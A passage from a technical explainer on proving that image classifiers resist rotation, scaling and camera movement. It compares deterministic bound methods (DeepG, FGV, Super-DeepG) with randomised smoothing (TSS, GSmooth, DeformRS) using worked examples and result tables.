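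Neighbouring intervals share an endpoint, so unlike the points of a grid, they leave no gaps. The picture counts towards certified accuracy if the check succeeds on every interval. If it fails on even one, there is no proof for the picture.

The simplest form of the third step is interval bound propagation. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1, its first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and its second lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Its lowest possible sum is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The usual nonlinear step, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so the program applies it to both ends of the interval.

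### Why plain intervals are loose

Interval arithmetic treats quantities as independent even when they depend on the same angle or scale. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with one corner pixel of a 3 by 3 image that is scaled by up to 2% either way. The pixel has the value 0.55, and its neighbours have the values 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49. In the interpolation formula, the corner pixel's weight ranges from 0.96 to 1, the weights of the two adjacent pixels from 0 to 0.02, and the diagonal neighbour's from 0 to 0.0004. Adding the lowest possible products of weight and value gives a lower bound of 0.53, and adding the highest gives an upper bound of 0.57.

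The pixel can't reach 0.57, because the four weights never add up to more than 1. When the neighbours have their highest weights, the corner's weight has fallen. Across the scales, the formula gives values between 0.528 and 0.550, so the computed interval is almost twice as wide as it needs to be.

The looseness gets worse when the network combines pixels. Suppose an edge slides across two pixels as the angle moves through an interval, so that one rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 while the other falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Their sum is always 1, so a network that is right whenever the sum is above 0.6 is right at every angle. But bounding each pixel separately only restricts it to between 0.2 and 0.8, which allows a sum of 0.4, so the proof fails.

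Splitting the interval in half tightens the bounds. In the first half, one pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and the other between 0.5 and 0.8, so their sum is at least 0.7 and the proof succeeds. The second half works the same way. However, the number of pieces multiplies when several settings vary together, so a hundred pieces for each of four settings makes 100 million combinations.

### DeepG: bounds that change with the angle

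Each bound can instead depend on the angle. The program replaces the two fixed numbers for each pixel with two straight lines, one below the pixel's value and one above it across the whole interval. In the sliding-edge example, the lines for the two pixels slope in opposite directions and add up to exactly 1.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduces DeepG, a program that finds such lines. The paper illustrates the method with one pixel in an image of a handwritten digit as the image is rotated by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45 degrees). Finding the lower line takes three steps.

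To find a lower bound on the pixel's value, DeepG first fits a line to samples. It rotates the picture by a few random angles φ and records the pixel's value at each. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Among the lines that never pass above these points, DeepG picks the one closest to them on average, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ. This line isn't yet a valid bound, because at φ = 0 it gives 1.07, which is brighter than white.

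DeepG bounds the error between samples using the residual, which is the pixel's true value minus the line. The residual is negative wherever the line is too high. To find how negative it can get, DeepG uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the residual can change with the angle. If the residual is r at the middle of a piece of width w, it can't be lower than r − Lw/2 anywhere in that piece. DeepG keeps splitting the piece with the lowest bound until it knows the largest error to within a chosen tolerance. Here the result is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.

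Lowering the line by 0.08 + 0.02 gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which lies below the pixel's value at every angle in the interval. The same steps with the directions reversed give the upper line.

A flat lower bound for this pixel could be no higher than 0.44, its value at 0.7 radians. The sloping bound is 0.88 at 0.1 radians, where the pixel's true value is 0.98.

DeepG obtains L by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative. This makes L larger than necessary, but more splitting makes up for the looseness, so the main effect is a longer computation.

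The lines then go to the verifier DeepPoly, which carries linear bounds through the network. The network's weighted sums add no looseness, because a weighted sum of lines is still a line. ReLU has a bend at zero, so where a neuron's input could be either negative or positive, the verifier has to enclose the bend between two straight lines. This adds looseness at each such neuron, which is why deep networks are harder to certify even with excellent pixel bounds.

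Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with plain intervals, giving both about the same running time. They took 100 test pictures from each dataset and dropped any that the network misclassified before transformation. The table gives percentages of the remaining pictures. They attacked each picture with 100 random transformations. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Collection and range | Attack found an error | Proved with intervals | Proved with DeepG |
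|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation within 30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST, shifts within 2 pixels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling within 20% | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation within 10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation within 2° and shear within 2% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |

Both columns of proofs use the same networks, so the bounds account for the whole difference. Intervals fail completely in the two rows with more than one setting, as expected, because the number of pieces multiplies with each added setting.

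DeepG improves on intervals partly by using sloping lines and partly by treating the whole calculation, from angle to pixel value, as one function. Balunović and colleagues also tried a version that put linear bounds on each addition and multiplication separately. For shifts within a quarter of a pixel, it certified 14% of pictures, compared with none for intervals and 90% for DeepG. Separate bounds do worse than DeepG because each operation adds a little looseness to the bounds it receives, and this builds up over the calculation.

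### Training a network so that proofs succeed

The networks in that table had been defended by training on randomly transformed pictures and on pictures with adversarial pixel noise. To measure the effect of this training, Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in several ways and tested it on shifts of up to 2 pixels. The last column covers the pictures for which the attack found no error and DeepG found no proof.

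| Training | Attack found an error | Proved with DeepG | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.0 | 12.0 | 36.0 |
| Random shifts | 4.0 | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Adversarial noise | 45.5 | 20.2 | 34.3 |
| Random shifts and adversarial noise | 1.0 | 77.0 | 22.0 |

Training with random shifts removes most of the errors that the attack can find, but half of the pictures remain undecided. Adding adversarial noise to the training hardly changes the attack's success but raises the certified share by 30 percentage points. The bounds always include some pictures that no shift could produce. These resemble shifted pictures with noise added, so a network that is robust to noise is easier to certify.

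Yang and colleagues went further and made the proof part of the training. This required a much faster verifier, because training has to compute bounds at every step. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) returns to plain intervals. The interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the picture's size, but not on what the picture shows, so FGV computes their ranges once and reuses them for thousands of pictures in parallel on a graphics processor. It also skips the weights that are zero, which are usually more than 99% of the total.

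Their training method, Certified Geometric Training (CGT), draws a random angle θ for each batch of pictures and minimises

κ · ℓ(scores at θ) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst scores between θ − ν and θ + ν).

Here ℓ is the loss. The worst scores come from FGV, which takes the lower bound for the true label and the upper bounds for all the others. The number ν sets the width of the interval. The weight κ starts at 1, so that the network first learns to classify, and then falls to 0.5. Checking every interval at each step would take far too long, so each step uses a new random angle, which covers the whole range over the course of training.

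On MNIST with rotations within 30 degrees, FGV certified 94.2% of the 10,000 test pictures at 0.00045 seconds each. DeepG, on its own adversarially trained network, certified 86% of 100 pictures at 19 seconds each. When scale, angle, contrast and brightness could all change slightly at once, the CGT network reached 92.6%, compared with 34% for DeepG and its network. On the same 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with rotations within 10 degrees, CGT and DeepG each certified 65%, but the CGT network had higher clean accuracy (80.5% against 71.2%).

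FGV makes up for its loose bounds by using very narrow intervals. For the CIFAR-10 rotations, each interval is 0.0002 degrees wide, so covering a range of 20 degrees takes 100,000 intervals.

How useful the method is depends on how the network was trained. Yang and colleagues used FGV to bound the steering angle that a self-driving network predicts from a road scene when the picture is rotated by up to 2 degrees. After ordinary training, the bounds were 180 degrees apart, which covers every possible answer. After CGT they were 5.4 degrees apart on average, and the network's average error fell from 6.1 to 5.4 degrees. The 180-degree result shows only that plain intervals can't usefully bound the ordinary network's prediction, not that its steering changes wildly when the picture tilts.

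An earlier tool, Semantify-NN (2020), also used intervals for rotation. Yang and colleagues describe it as strictly less precise than DeepG, and their own interval calculation is orders of magnitude faster. Later comparisons therefore mostly leave Semantify-NN out.

### Super-DeepG: tight bounds at higher speed

Until recently, people had to choose between DeepG's tight but slow bounds and FGV's fast but loose ones. In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues published Super-DeepG, which computes the same kind of bounds as DeepG in a form suited to graphics processors. It changes two of the three steps.

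The first change is how Super-DeepG fits the line. DeepG solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel. The best line below a set of points must touch at least one of them, since otherwise one could raise it. So for each sampled point, Super-DeepG computes the best slope for a line through it with a short formula, then keeps the best of these lines. Ten samples are enough in practice.

The second change is in how the largest error is found. DeepG splits the interval one piece at a time, choosing where to split next as it goes, which is hard to do in parallel. Super-DeepG cuts the interval into equal pieces at the start and checks them all at once. On the MNIST rotations, the limit on the residual's rate of change was 29 per radian, or about half of the range from black to white per degree. If a one-degree interval is cut into 250 pieces, the residual anywhere in a piece is within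 about 0.001 of its value at the middle of that piece.

On MNIST with rotations within 30 degrees, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 98% of pictures, which was every one that the network labelled correctly when unaltered. Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per picture and DeepG took 211. On CIFAR-10 with rotations within 10 degrees, both certified 65%, with Super-DeepG taking 7.6 seconds per picture and DeepG about 2,390. Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds when it used only ten samples per interval.

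Part of this speed-up comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and can't use a graphics processor. The CIFAR-10 comparison also looks unusually favourable to Super-DeepG, because Yang and colleagues had measured 78 seconds per picture for DeepG on the same task, with the same 65% certified. The fastest version of Super-DeepG is still about 40 times faster than that.

The next table compares Super-DeepG with FGV on networks trained without CGT. Each FGV result is the best over several interval widths. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 categories.

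| Collection and range | Clean accuracy | Certified, FGV | Certified, Super-DeepG | Super-DeepG, seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation within 30° | 98 | 70 | 98 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation within 10° | 74 | 23 | 65 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling within 1% | 79 | 24 | 75 | 0.20 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation within 5° | 59 | 10 | 18 | 3.73 |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling within 2% | 59 | 35 | 36 | 4.34 |

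Each row is based on 100 test pictures, so the 18% could be off by about 8 points either way by chance. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks come from the DeepG experiments and had adversarial training. The Tiny ImageNet network comes from a verification competition, and Cohen and colleagues say it was not specially trained for geometric robustness. It may still have been trained against pixel noise, so its 18% may not apply to an undefended network.

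FGV's results on CIFAR-10 stopped improving as the intervals shrank. For rotation, FGV certified 23% with intervals of 0.00002 degrees and still 23% with intervals a tenth as wide, which took 443 seconds per picture. Narrower intervals should keep tightening the bounds, but rounding may prevent this, because such tiny rotations move a pixel by less than the number formats usually used in machine learning can represent.

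On networks trained with CGT, the two tools are much closer. Both certify about 94% of the MNIST pictures, though FGV is far faster. Both also certify about 63% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, in roughly a second each. But specialised training seems to lower accuracy substantially on Tiny ImageNet. The small CGT network for rotations within 5 degrees has 26% clean accuracy and 13% certified accuracy, while the competition network has 59% and 18%. This comparison is only rough, because the networks and the number of test pictures differ.

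These ranges are much narrower than most of the ranges over which undefended networks lost much of their accuracy. For example, scaling a CIFAR-10 image by 1% moves its edges by about a sixth of a pixel.

### Bent lines, or more intervals?

A straight line fits badly when a pixel's value both rises and falls within an interval. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) therefore uses several lines for each bound. As Durand and colleagues explain, the lower bound at each angle is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines. These bounds can bend to follow the curve more closely.

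These bounds are tighter, but they need a slower verifier. For MNIST rotations within 30 degrees, split into 6-degree intervals, the published result for bent lines is 91% certified, at 28 seconds per picture. Cohen and colleagues certified 86% with straight lines and the same intervals, at 1.1 seconds per picture. They then reached their 98% just by shortening the intervals to one degree. At least for rotation alone, adding intervals seems to be a better use of computing time than making the bounds more complicated.

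With 6-degree intervals, 12 of the 98 correctly classified digits had no proof, but narrowing the intervals to one degree proved all 12 safe at every angle in the range.

### Moving the camera instead of the picture

Rotating a picture within its own plane covers only one way in which a camera can move. When a camera turns sideways or changes position, nearer and farther parts of the scene shift by different amounts. For a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, a formula called a homography gives the exact relation between the two views. A point at (u, v) in one view moves in the other to

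((h₁u + h₂v + h₃)/(h₇u + h₈v + h₉), (h₄u + h₅v + h₆)/(h₇u + h₈v + h₉)),

where the nine numbers depend on the camera and its movement. The common denominator produces the perspective. In a plain rotation, scaling, shift or shear, it is always 1.

In May 2026, Durand and colleagues extended the bent-line method to homographies. The denominator complicates the Lipschitz step because wherever it reaches zero, the position jumps and its rate of change has no limit. They found that sideways turns cause this only at 72 degrees or more, far outside the ranges they tested.

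Durand and colleagues first tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each dataset. For MNIST, the share of images with a proof fell from 76% for sideways camera turns of up to 1 degree to 25% for turns of up to 5 degrees, and to zero for turns of up to 10 degrees. Larger turns are harder for the network, and they also make the pixel curves more complicated and the bounds looser. The usual remedy, they say, is to use smaller intervals. The traffic-sign networks had no proofs for sideways turns or for five other camera movements. Across all six movements, 178 checks ran out of time, and the average verification took almost an hour and a half.

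The last test by Durand and colleagues comes closest to an undefended classifier in real use. The network, trained without a robustness objective, classifies whether the runway is visible in a picture from an approaching aircraft, to help the pilot decide whether to continue the landing. They certified 16% of the test pictures for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

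They interpret this as limited robustness and a practical weakness of the classifier, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that a picture is misclassified. From several hundred metres away, moving the camera by 10 centimetres shifts the runway in the picture by only a small fraction of a pixel. That is unlikely to be enough to fool the classifier on most of the other 84% of pictures. It is at least as plausible that proofs are hard to find for an ordinarily trained network, and an attack over the same movements would help distinguish the two explanations.

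## How does randomised smoothing give a guarantee for rotation and scaling, and at what cost?

Bounds on pixel values usually get looser with each layer, so proofs that rely on them have mostly been limited to small pictures and narrow ranges. Randomised smoothing instead runs the network on many randomly altered copies of a picture, returns the most common label, and calculates a guarantee from the size of the majority. Because it doesn't analyse the layers, it works with a network of any size, including ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

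### A vote over noisy copies

The standard result concerns pixel noise and comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Take any classifier and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives the noisy picture its most likely label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier returns the most likely label, and it returns the same label for every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

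R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy pictures, one around the original picture and one around the altered one. The clouds overlap, so a label that wins nearly all the votes in one must still win many in the other. With two labels, the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change, here 2.33 standard deviations from the original. If an attacker moves the picture by 1.0, or two standard deviations, the boundary is still 0.33 standard deviations away and the original label gets 63% of the votes. At a distance of 1.16, its share falls to 50%. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter show that nobody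 can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the program counts votes and uses a lower bound on pA that holds with a chosen probability. If all 10,000 votes agree and the permitted chance of error is 0.1%, the bound is 0.9993. Taking pB as 1 − pA then gives a radius of at most 3.2σ.

On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The three classifiers' clean accuracy fell from 67% to 57% to 44%, because the larger radii needed more noise. A distance of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change from black to white, or 1,000 values to change by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel in a picture 32 pixels wide gives a distance of 5.7, so a single guarantee of this kind can't cover a rotation of 30 degrees.

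### Smoothing over the setting itself

Some transformations allow a much more direct method because they compose, meaning that applying them twice has the same effect as applying them once with another setting. For example, applying Gaussian blur with a squared radius of 4 and then 9 gives the same picture as applying it once with 13.

Li and colleagues use this property in TSS, short for transformation-specific smoothing. To protect against blur, the classifier blurs each copy by a random amount and takes a vote. If the picture is already blurred, its copies match those the original would have produced with every random amount raised by the same constant. The argument about overlapping clouds therefore applies to the amount of blur, and the pixel distance between the sharp and blurred pictures no longer matters. The amount of blur can't be negative, so the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian.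 Exponentially distributed noise gave the largest average radius on all three image collections.

Smoothing certifies brightness changes in the same way. To certify changes of up to 0.4 on ImageNet, Li and colleagues vary the brightness of the copies with a standard deviation of 0.4. By the formula above, the correct label needs about 84% of the votes. They certified 70.0% of pictures, and clean accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended network. The guarantee holds only if the new pixel values are not clipped. If a pixel at 0.8 rises by 0.4 and is clipped to 1, lowering it by 0.4 gives 0.6 instead of 0.8.

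TSS also treats two successive shifts with mirrored filling as equivalent to a single shift, but this isn't quite true of shifts as the paper defines them. Shifting a picture one pixel to the right drops its last column, and shifting it back fills that column with mirrored content. The property does hold for shifts that wrap round. The certified accuracies for shifts therefore seem less secure than those for blur and brightness.

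### From a few hundred angles to every angle

Rotating an image twice doesn't give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle, because each rotation interpolates the pixel values. If a picture arrives turned by 15 degrees and the classifier turns it again by random angles, every copy has been interpolated twice. None of them exactly matches the copies of the original, which were interpolated once, so the vote on the original doesn't determine the vote on the rotated picture.

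For rotation and scaling, TSS returns to pixel noise and covers the curve of rotated pictures with many small balls, one around each of a set of sampled angles:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles in the range, including both ends, and rotate the original picture by each.
2. At each angle, add random pixel noise up to 10,000 times and count the votes. Check that the correct label wins, compute the radius, and keep the smallest radius, R.
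3. Find a number M such that, at every angle in the range, the rotated picture is within an ℓ2 distance M of one of the sampled pictures.
4. Certify the picture if M is less than R.

Every rotated picture then lies inside one of the balls, so no angle in the range can change the smoothed classifier's label. The votes use only pixel noise, but Li and colleagues train the network on randomly rotated pictures, using angles of up to 35 degrees to prepare it for a range of 30 degrees.

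Finding M requires a second level of sampling. The program places many fine angles between each pair of neighbouring sampled angles, rotates the picture to each fine angle, and measures its squared distance from the pictures at the sampled angles. Between two neighbouring fine angles, the squared distance can't exceed the average of the two measured values plus L times the gap between the angles. L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the squared distance changes with the angle, and a formula gives it directly from the picture. Pixels add more to L if they are far from the centre, because they move faster, or if their path crosses strong contrasts.

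Using two levels saves a lot of computation, because the fine angles need only pixel comparisons and no votes. The next table shows how the numbers of angles affect the result on CIFAR-10 for rotations within 10 degrees combined with brightness changes of up to 10%. The last two columns give certified accuracy in per cent.

| Sampled angles | Fine angles per gap | Average M | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.12 |
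|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| 556 | 200 | 0.13 | 42.0 | 60.4 |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.32 | 1.2 | 29.2 |
| 56 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 3.4 |

In the first row, the sampled angles are 0.036 degrees apart. With σ = 0.05 and ignoring the brightness change, the correct label must win about 84% of the votes at every sampled angle if M is 0.05, and about 99.6% if M is 0.13. If M is 0.32, the required radius is 6.4σ, which 10,000 votes cannot certify even if they all agree. Adding more noise can allow certification with a larger M, but it also makes the network less accurate.

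The program also saves time by counting votes in batches. It moves on to the next angle as soon as the radius is certain to exceed M, and stops work on the picture at the first angle that fails, so close decisions take longest. With σ = 0.05, certification took an average of 62 seconds per picture in the first row and 490 seconds in the second.

Scaling follows the same procedure, with sampled ratios in place of sampled angles and a different formula for L.

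### What the 0.1% chance of error means

The 0.1% chance of error in each TSS certificate is the chance that the random votes give a misleading estimate of pA. A correct certificate covers every angle in the range, so the 0.1% is not the share of angles that may fail.

If the chance of a misleading vote count is at most 0.1% at each sampled angle, the chance of a false certificate is also at most 0.1%, even with hundreds of sampled angles. Suppose the smoothed classifier is wrong at some angle. The true radius at the sampled picture closest to that angle must then be no larger than M, since otherwise the ball would have covered the angle. A false certificate therefore requires a misleading vote count at that one sampled angle. The 0.1% allowance must account for the repeated checks as the votes come in. Over 500 test pictures, the expected number of false certificates is then at most 0.5.

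### Certified and undefended networks compared

The table compares the TSS networks with undefended networks of the same design. All figures are percentages of 500 test images. The attack columns show the lowest accuracy under random and adaptive attacks.

| Collection and range | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Undefended, attacked | TSS, clean | Undefended, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation within 50° | 97.4 | 98.2 | 11.0 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
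| MNIST, scaling within 30% | 97.2 | 99.2 | 89.2 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation within 10° | 70.6 | 76.4 | 65.4 | 83.2 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation within 30° | 63.6 | 69.2 | 21.4 | 82.6 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling within 30% | 58.8 | 67.0 | 51.2 | 79.8 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet, rotation within 30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 74.4 |
| ImageNet, scaling within 30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 | 50.8 | 74.4 |

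In all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows, the certified accuracy of TSS is higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack. Apart from the small chance of error in the votes, the TSS network must therefore have the higher worst-case accuracy on these test pictures, and a better attack could not change that. For CIFAR-10 rotations within 30 degrees, its worst-case accuracy is at least 42 percentage points higher, but its clean accuracy is 6 points lower.

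The protection also fades gradually outside the range used in training. When Li and colleagues widened the CIFAR-10 rotations from 30 to 60 degrees, the same TSS classifier kept 37.4% certified accuracy, while attacks reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 3.2%.

Smoothing's advantage over the deterministic proofs of its time was clearest for wide ranges of rotation and scaling. Given about 1,000 seconds per picture, the deterministic method DeepG certified 10.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures for rotations within 30 degrees and none for scaling within 30%.

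### Why the undefended network does better on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the undefended network matches TSS under rotation and beats it under scaling. For rotation, which network leads depends on the attack, and the gap is never more than about 2 points. With 500 pictures, chance typically produces a gap of about 3 points. For scaling, the undefended network leads by 12.6 points under random attack and 13.4 under adaptive attacks, which is about four times the typical chance gap and so very unlikely to be luck.

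This is mostly because TSS lowers clean accuracy. The TSS network for rotation has a clean accuracy of 46.2% and keeps about 82% of its correct answers under attack. The undefended network has a clean accuracy of 74.4% but keeps only half of its correct answers, so the two have about the same accuracy under attack. Under scaling, TSS keeps 72% of its correct answers and the undefended network 67%, so the defence adds little stability while lowering clean accuracy by 24 points.

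The undefended network's 49.8% accuracy under scaling is not a proven worst case, but the true figure seems unlikely to be much lower. Scaling has only one parameter to search, and increasing the gradient-based attack's starting points from 10 to 100 reduced accuracy only from 50.6% to 49.8%.

Once the attacker can also change the brightness, even the proved accuracy of TSS is higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack. For rotation with brightness changes of up to 20%, the figures are 26.8% for TSS and 21.2% for the undefended network. For scaling with brightness changes of up to 30%, they are 23.4% and 8.8%.

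### The price in accuracy and computing time

The ImageNet networks lose so much clean accuracy because they have to classify very noisy pictures. With σ = 0.5, the typical change to each pixel value is half of the range from black to white. Li and colleagues also tried half and twice as much noise, with these results in per cent:

| σ | Rotation, certified | Rotation, clean | Scaling, certified | Scaling, clean |
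|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8 | 55.6 | 7.2 | 58.8 |
| 0.5 | 30.4 | 46.2 | 26.4 | 50.8 |
| 1.0 | 20.0 | 32.2 | 17.4 | 33.8 |

For a given vote, the radius grows in proportion to the noise level σ. The noise must be large enough for the balls to reach from one sampled angle to the next, but too much makes the network get many pictures wrong, and a picture that the smoothed classifier mislabels can't count as certified.

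Voting reduces accuracy much less than the pixel noise does. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 72.2% when the copies varied only in contrast and brightness, and 73.0% when they varied only in position. Rotations need far less pixel noise on CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.05) than on ImageNet. Most of the difference probably arises because ImageNet images are larger, so the same rotation moves their outer pixels further and changes many more values.

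Sampling more angles would make M smaller, so less noise would be needed. Li and colleagues point out that on CIFAR-10 this can raise both certified and clean accuracy, though the computation takes longer. Some of the accuracy lost on ImageNet may therefore be due to limited computing time. Li and colleagues also did not tune the noise levels or fully explore better ways of training the networks.

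Certification is slow. On one Tesla T4 graphics processor, certifying a picture for rotation took 20 seconds on MNIST, 141 seconds on CIFAR-10 (for the range of 30 degrees) and 2,358 seconds (39 minutes) on ImageNet. Certifying an ImageNet picture for scaling took 20 minutes. At that speed, certifying the 500 ImageNet pictures for rotation alone would take nearly two weeks. Certifying for brightness took only 45 seconds per picture, because it needs one vote instead of one at each sampled angle.

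The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so in everyday use even a prediction without a certificate requires running the network many times instead of once.

### When the original picture is missing

TSS needs the original to certify a picture, but a classifier in use may receive a picture that someone has already rotated, without a copy of the original.

For pixel noise this makes no difference. If the received picture is within distance R of the original, the original is also within R of the received picture, so a guarantee computed around one covers the other. With an interpolated rotation, turning the received picture back gives a slightly blurred version of the original. A proof that the label stays the same under further rotations of the received picture therefore doesn't show that the original had the same label.

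Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, separate three levels of protection:

- A heuristic defence takes a vote over random rotations and ignores the interpolation error. It may work well, but it proves nothing about interpolated rotations.
- A distributional guarantee comes from original test pictures, before the classifier goes into use. The certified share estimates how often the classifier will withstand the transformation on new pictures of the same kind.
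- An individual guarantee applies to the picture that the classifier has just received, and proves that the original would have had the same label.

DeepG gives a distributional guarantee, as do methods such as TSS that cover the rotated pictures with many small balls. Such a guarantee is useful for judging how reliable a classifier is overall, but it doesn't help a system decide whether to trust a particular answer.

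Fischer and colleagues' method takes an outer vote over random angles and, at each angle, an inner vote over pixel noise. Suppose that turning the picture twice never differs from turning it once by the combined angle by more than a distance E, and that the inner vote is stable against any change up to size E. The inner vote then gives the same label either way, so the outer vote behaves as if rotations composed. The usual formula then gives a radius in degrees, because σ is the spread of the random angles. In practice, the bound E holds for most random angles but not all, so the program subtracts the failure rate from pA and adds it to pB.

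For an individual guarantee, the program must find E without the original picture. It computes lower and upper bounds on each pixel of every picture that a permitted rotation could have turned into the received one. This takes a lot of computation, which Fischer and colleagues say makes tight certificates hard to obtain. As one compromise, they estimate E from training pictures instead, so that the guarantee holds for a new picture with a stated probability.

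Their distributional method certified 22% of CIFAR-10 pictures for rotations within 30 degrees, while TSS certified 63.6%. According to Li and colleagues, the interval calculation was too slow and too loose on ImageNet, so Fischer and colleagues estimated the interpolation error there by sampling. With that estimate, they certified 16% of ImageNet pictures against an attacker who tries ten random rotations, whereas TSS certified 30.4% against every angle in the range.

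### What later methods have added

TSS needs a new mathematical analysis for each kind of interpolated transformation. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training a second network to imitate the transformation. This network converts the picture and the transformation's setting into two lists of numbers, adds them, and turns the sum into the transformed picture. The method adds random noise to both the setting and the sum. The noise in the sum accounts for the part of the transformation that doesn't compose. The method then calculates a radius for the imitation and reduces it according to how far the imitation can differ from the real transformation.

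GSmooth extended smoothing to effects that had no previous certificate. On CIFAR-10, it certified 44.6% of pictures for zoom blur and 45.3% for pixelation. It did not improve on TSS for rotation or scaling.

| Collection and range | TSS | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation within 50° | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation within 10° | 70.6 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling within 30% | 58.8 | 54.3 |

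Hao and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate Lipschitz bound in TSS explains the difference. They did not test on ImageNet. Their guarantee also depends on the largest imitation error and the largest value of a derivative of the second network. A full proof needs reliable upper bounds on both over the whole range, which checking a finite number of settings would not provide.

For rotations within 10 degrees, *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports certified accuracies of 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on ImageNet, which look far better at first sight. The method rotates the image by random angles and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. If the angles are drawn uniformly between −λ and λ, the guarantee covers rotations of up to λ(pA − pB) either way. For example, if λ is 18 degrees, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, it covers rotations of up to 14.4 degrees.

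However, this guarantee covers only an attacker who can change the angle inside the classifier's own rotation step, not one who changes the picture beforehand. In the definition that Alfarra and colleagues use, an attack shifts the centre of the random angles, and the program then rotates the original picture by each new angle in a single interpolation. A picture that is already rotated has to be interpolated a second time, and the proof does not bound the error this adds. Alfarra and colleagues say that TSS and the work of Fischer and colleagues are not directly comparable with theirs because the threat is different. The 91.8% is therefore not an improvement on the 70.6% that TSS reached for the same range.

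DeformRS adds certificates for any affine change, which takes six numbers to describe and can combine rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting, and for smooth warps of the whole picture. These certificates have the same gap when the input has already been interpolated.

For narrow ranges on small pictures, deterministic proofs are now competitive with smoothing. For CIFAR-10 rotations within 10 degrees, TSS certified 70.6% of test pictures and took 53 seconds per picture, while Super-DeepG certified 65% and took about 2 seconds per picture, with no chance of sampling error. The networks and test pictures differed, though, and TSS ran on older hardware.

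## When does the gap justify a certified defence?

The case for certified defences rests on four claims:

1. An attack gives only an upper bound on a classifier's worst-case accuracy.
2. Some uses need a lower bound.
3. Over a continuous range of angles or scales, only a proof gives one.
4. Proofs rarely succeed on a classifier that nobody built or trained for them.

If all four claims are true, those uses need a certified defence. A finite search leaves gaps between the settings it tries, which is why attacks are limited and proof is needed. The claim that proofs rarely succeed on ordinary classifiers describes today's tools and may not last, because Super-DeepG already certifies some Tiny ImageNet pictures on a network with no special geometric training. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which uses need a lower bound.

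The poor scores of undefended networks show that there is a problem, but they are not among the four claims and would not establish the conclusion on their own. Worst-of-10 training already removes most of the problem on small pictures, and someone who only wants fewer errors could stop there. The four claims would apply even to a network on which no attack had ever found an error, because there would still be untested angles.

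Brittleness makes the argument for a certified defence more pressing. If networks hardly ever failed under rotation, errors between the tested angles would be unlikely, and few people would go to the trouble of proving that there are none.

### When random tests are enough

Suppose a classifier sorts forms that were scanned slightly crooked. Nobody chooses the angles to cause errors, so the operator cares about the share of forms the classifier gets wrong. Random testing can put an upper limit on that share.

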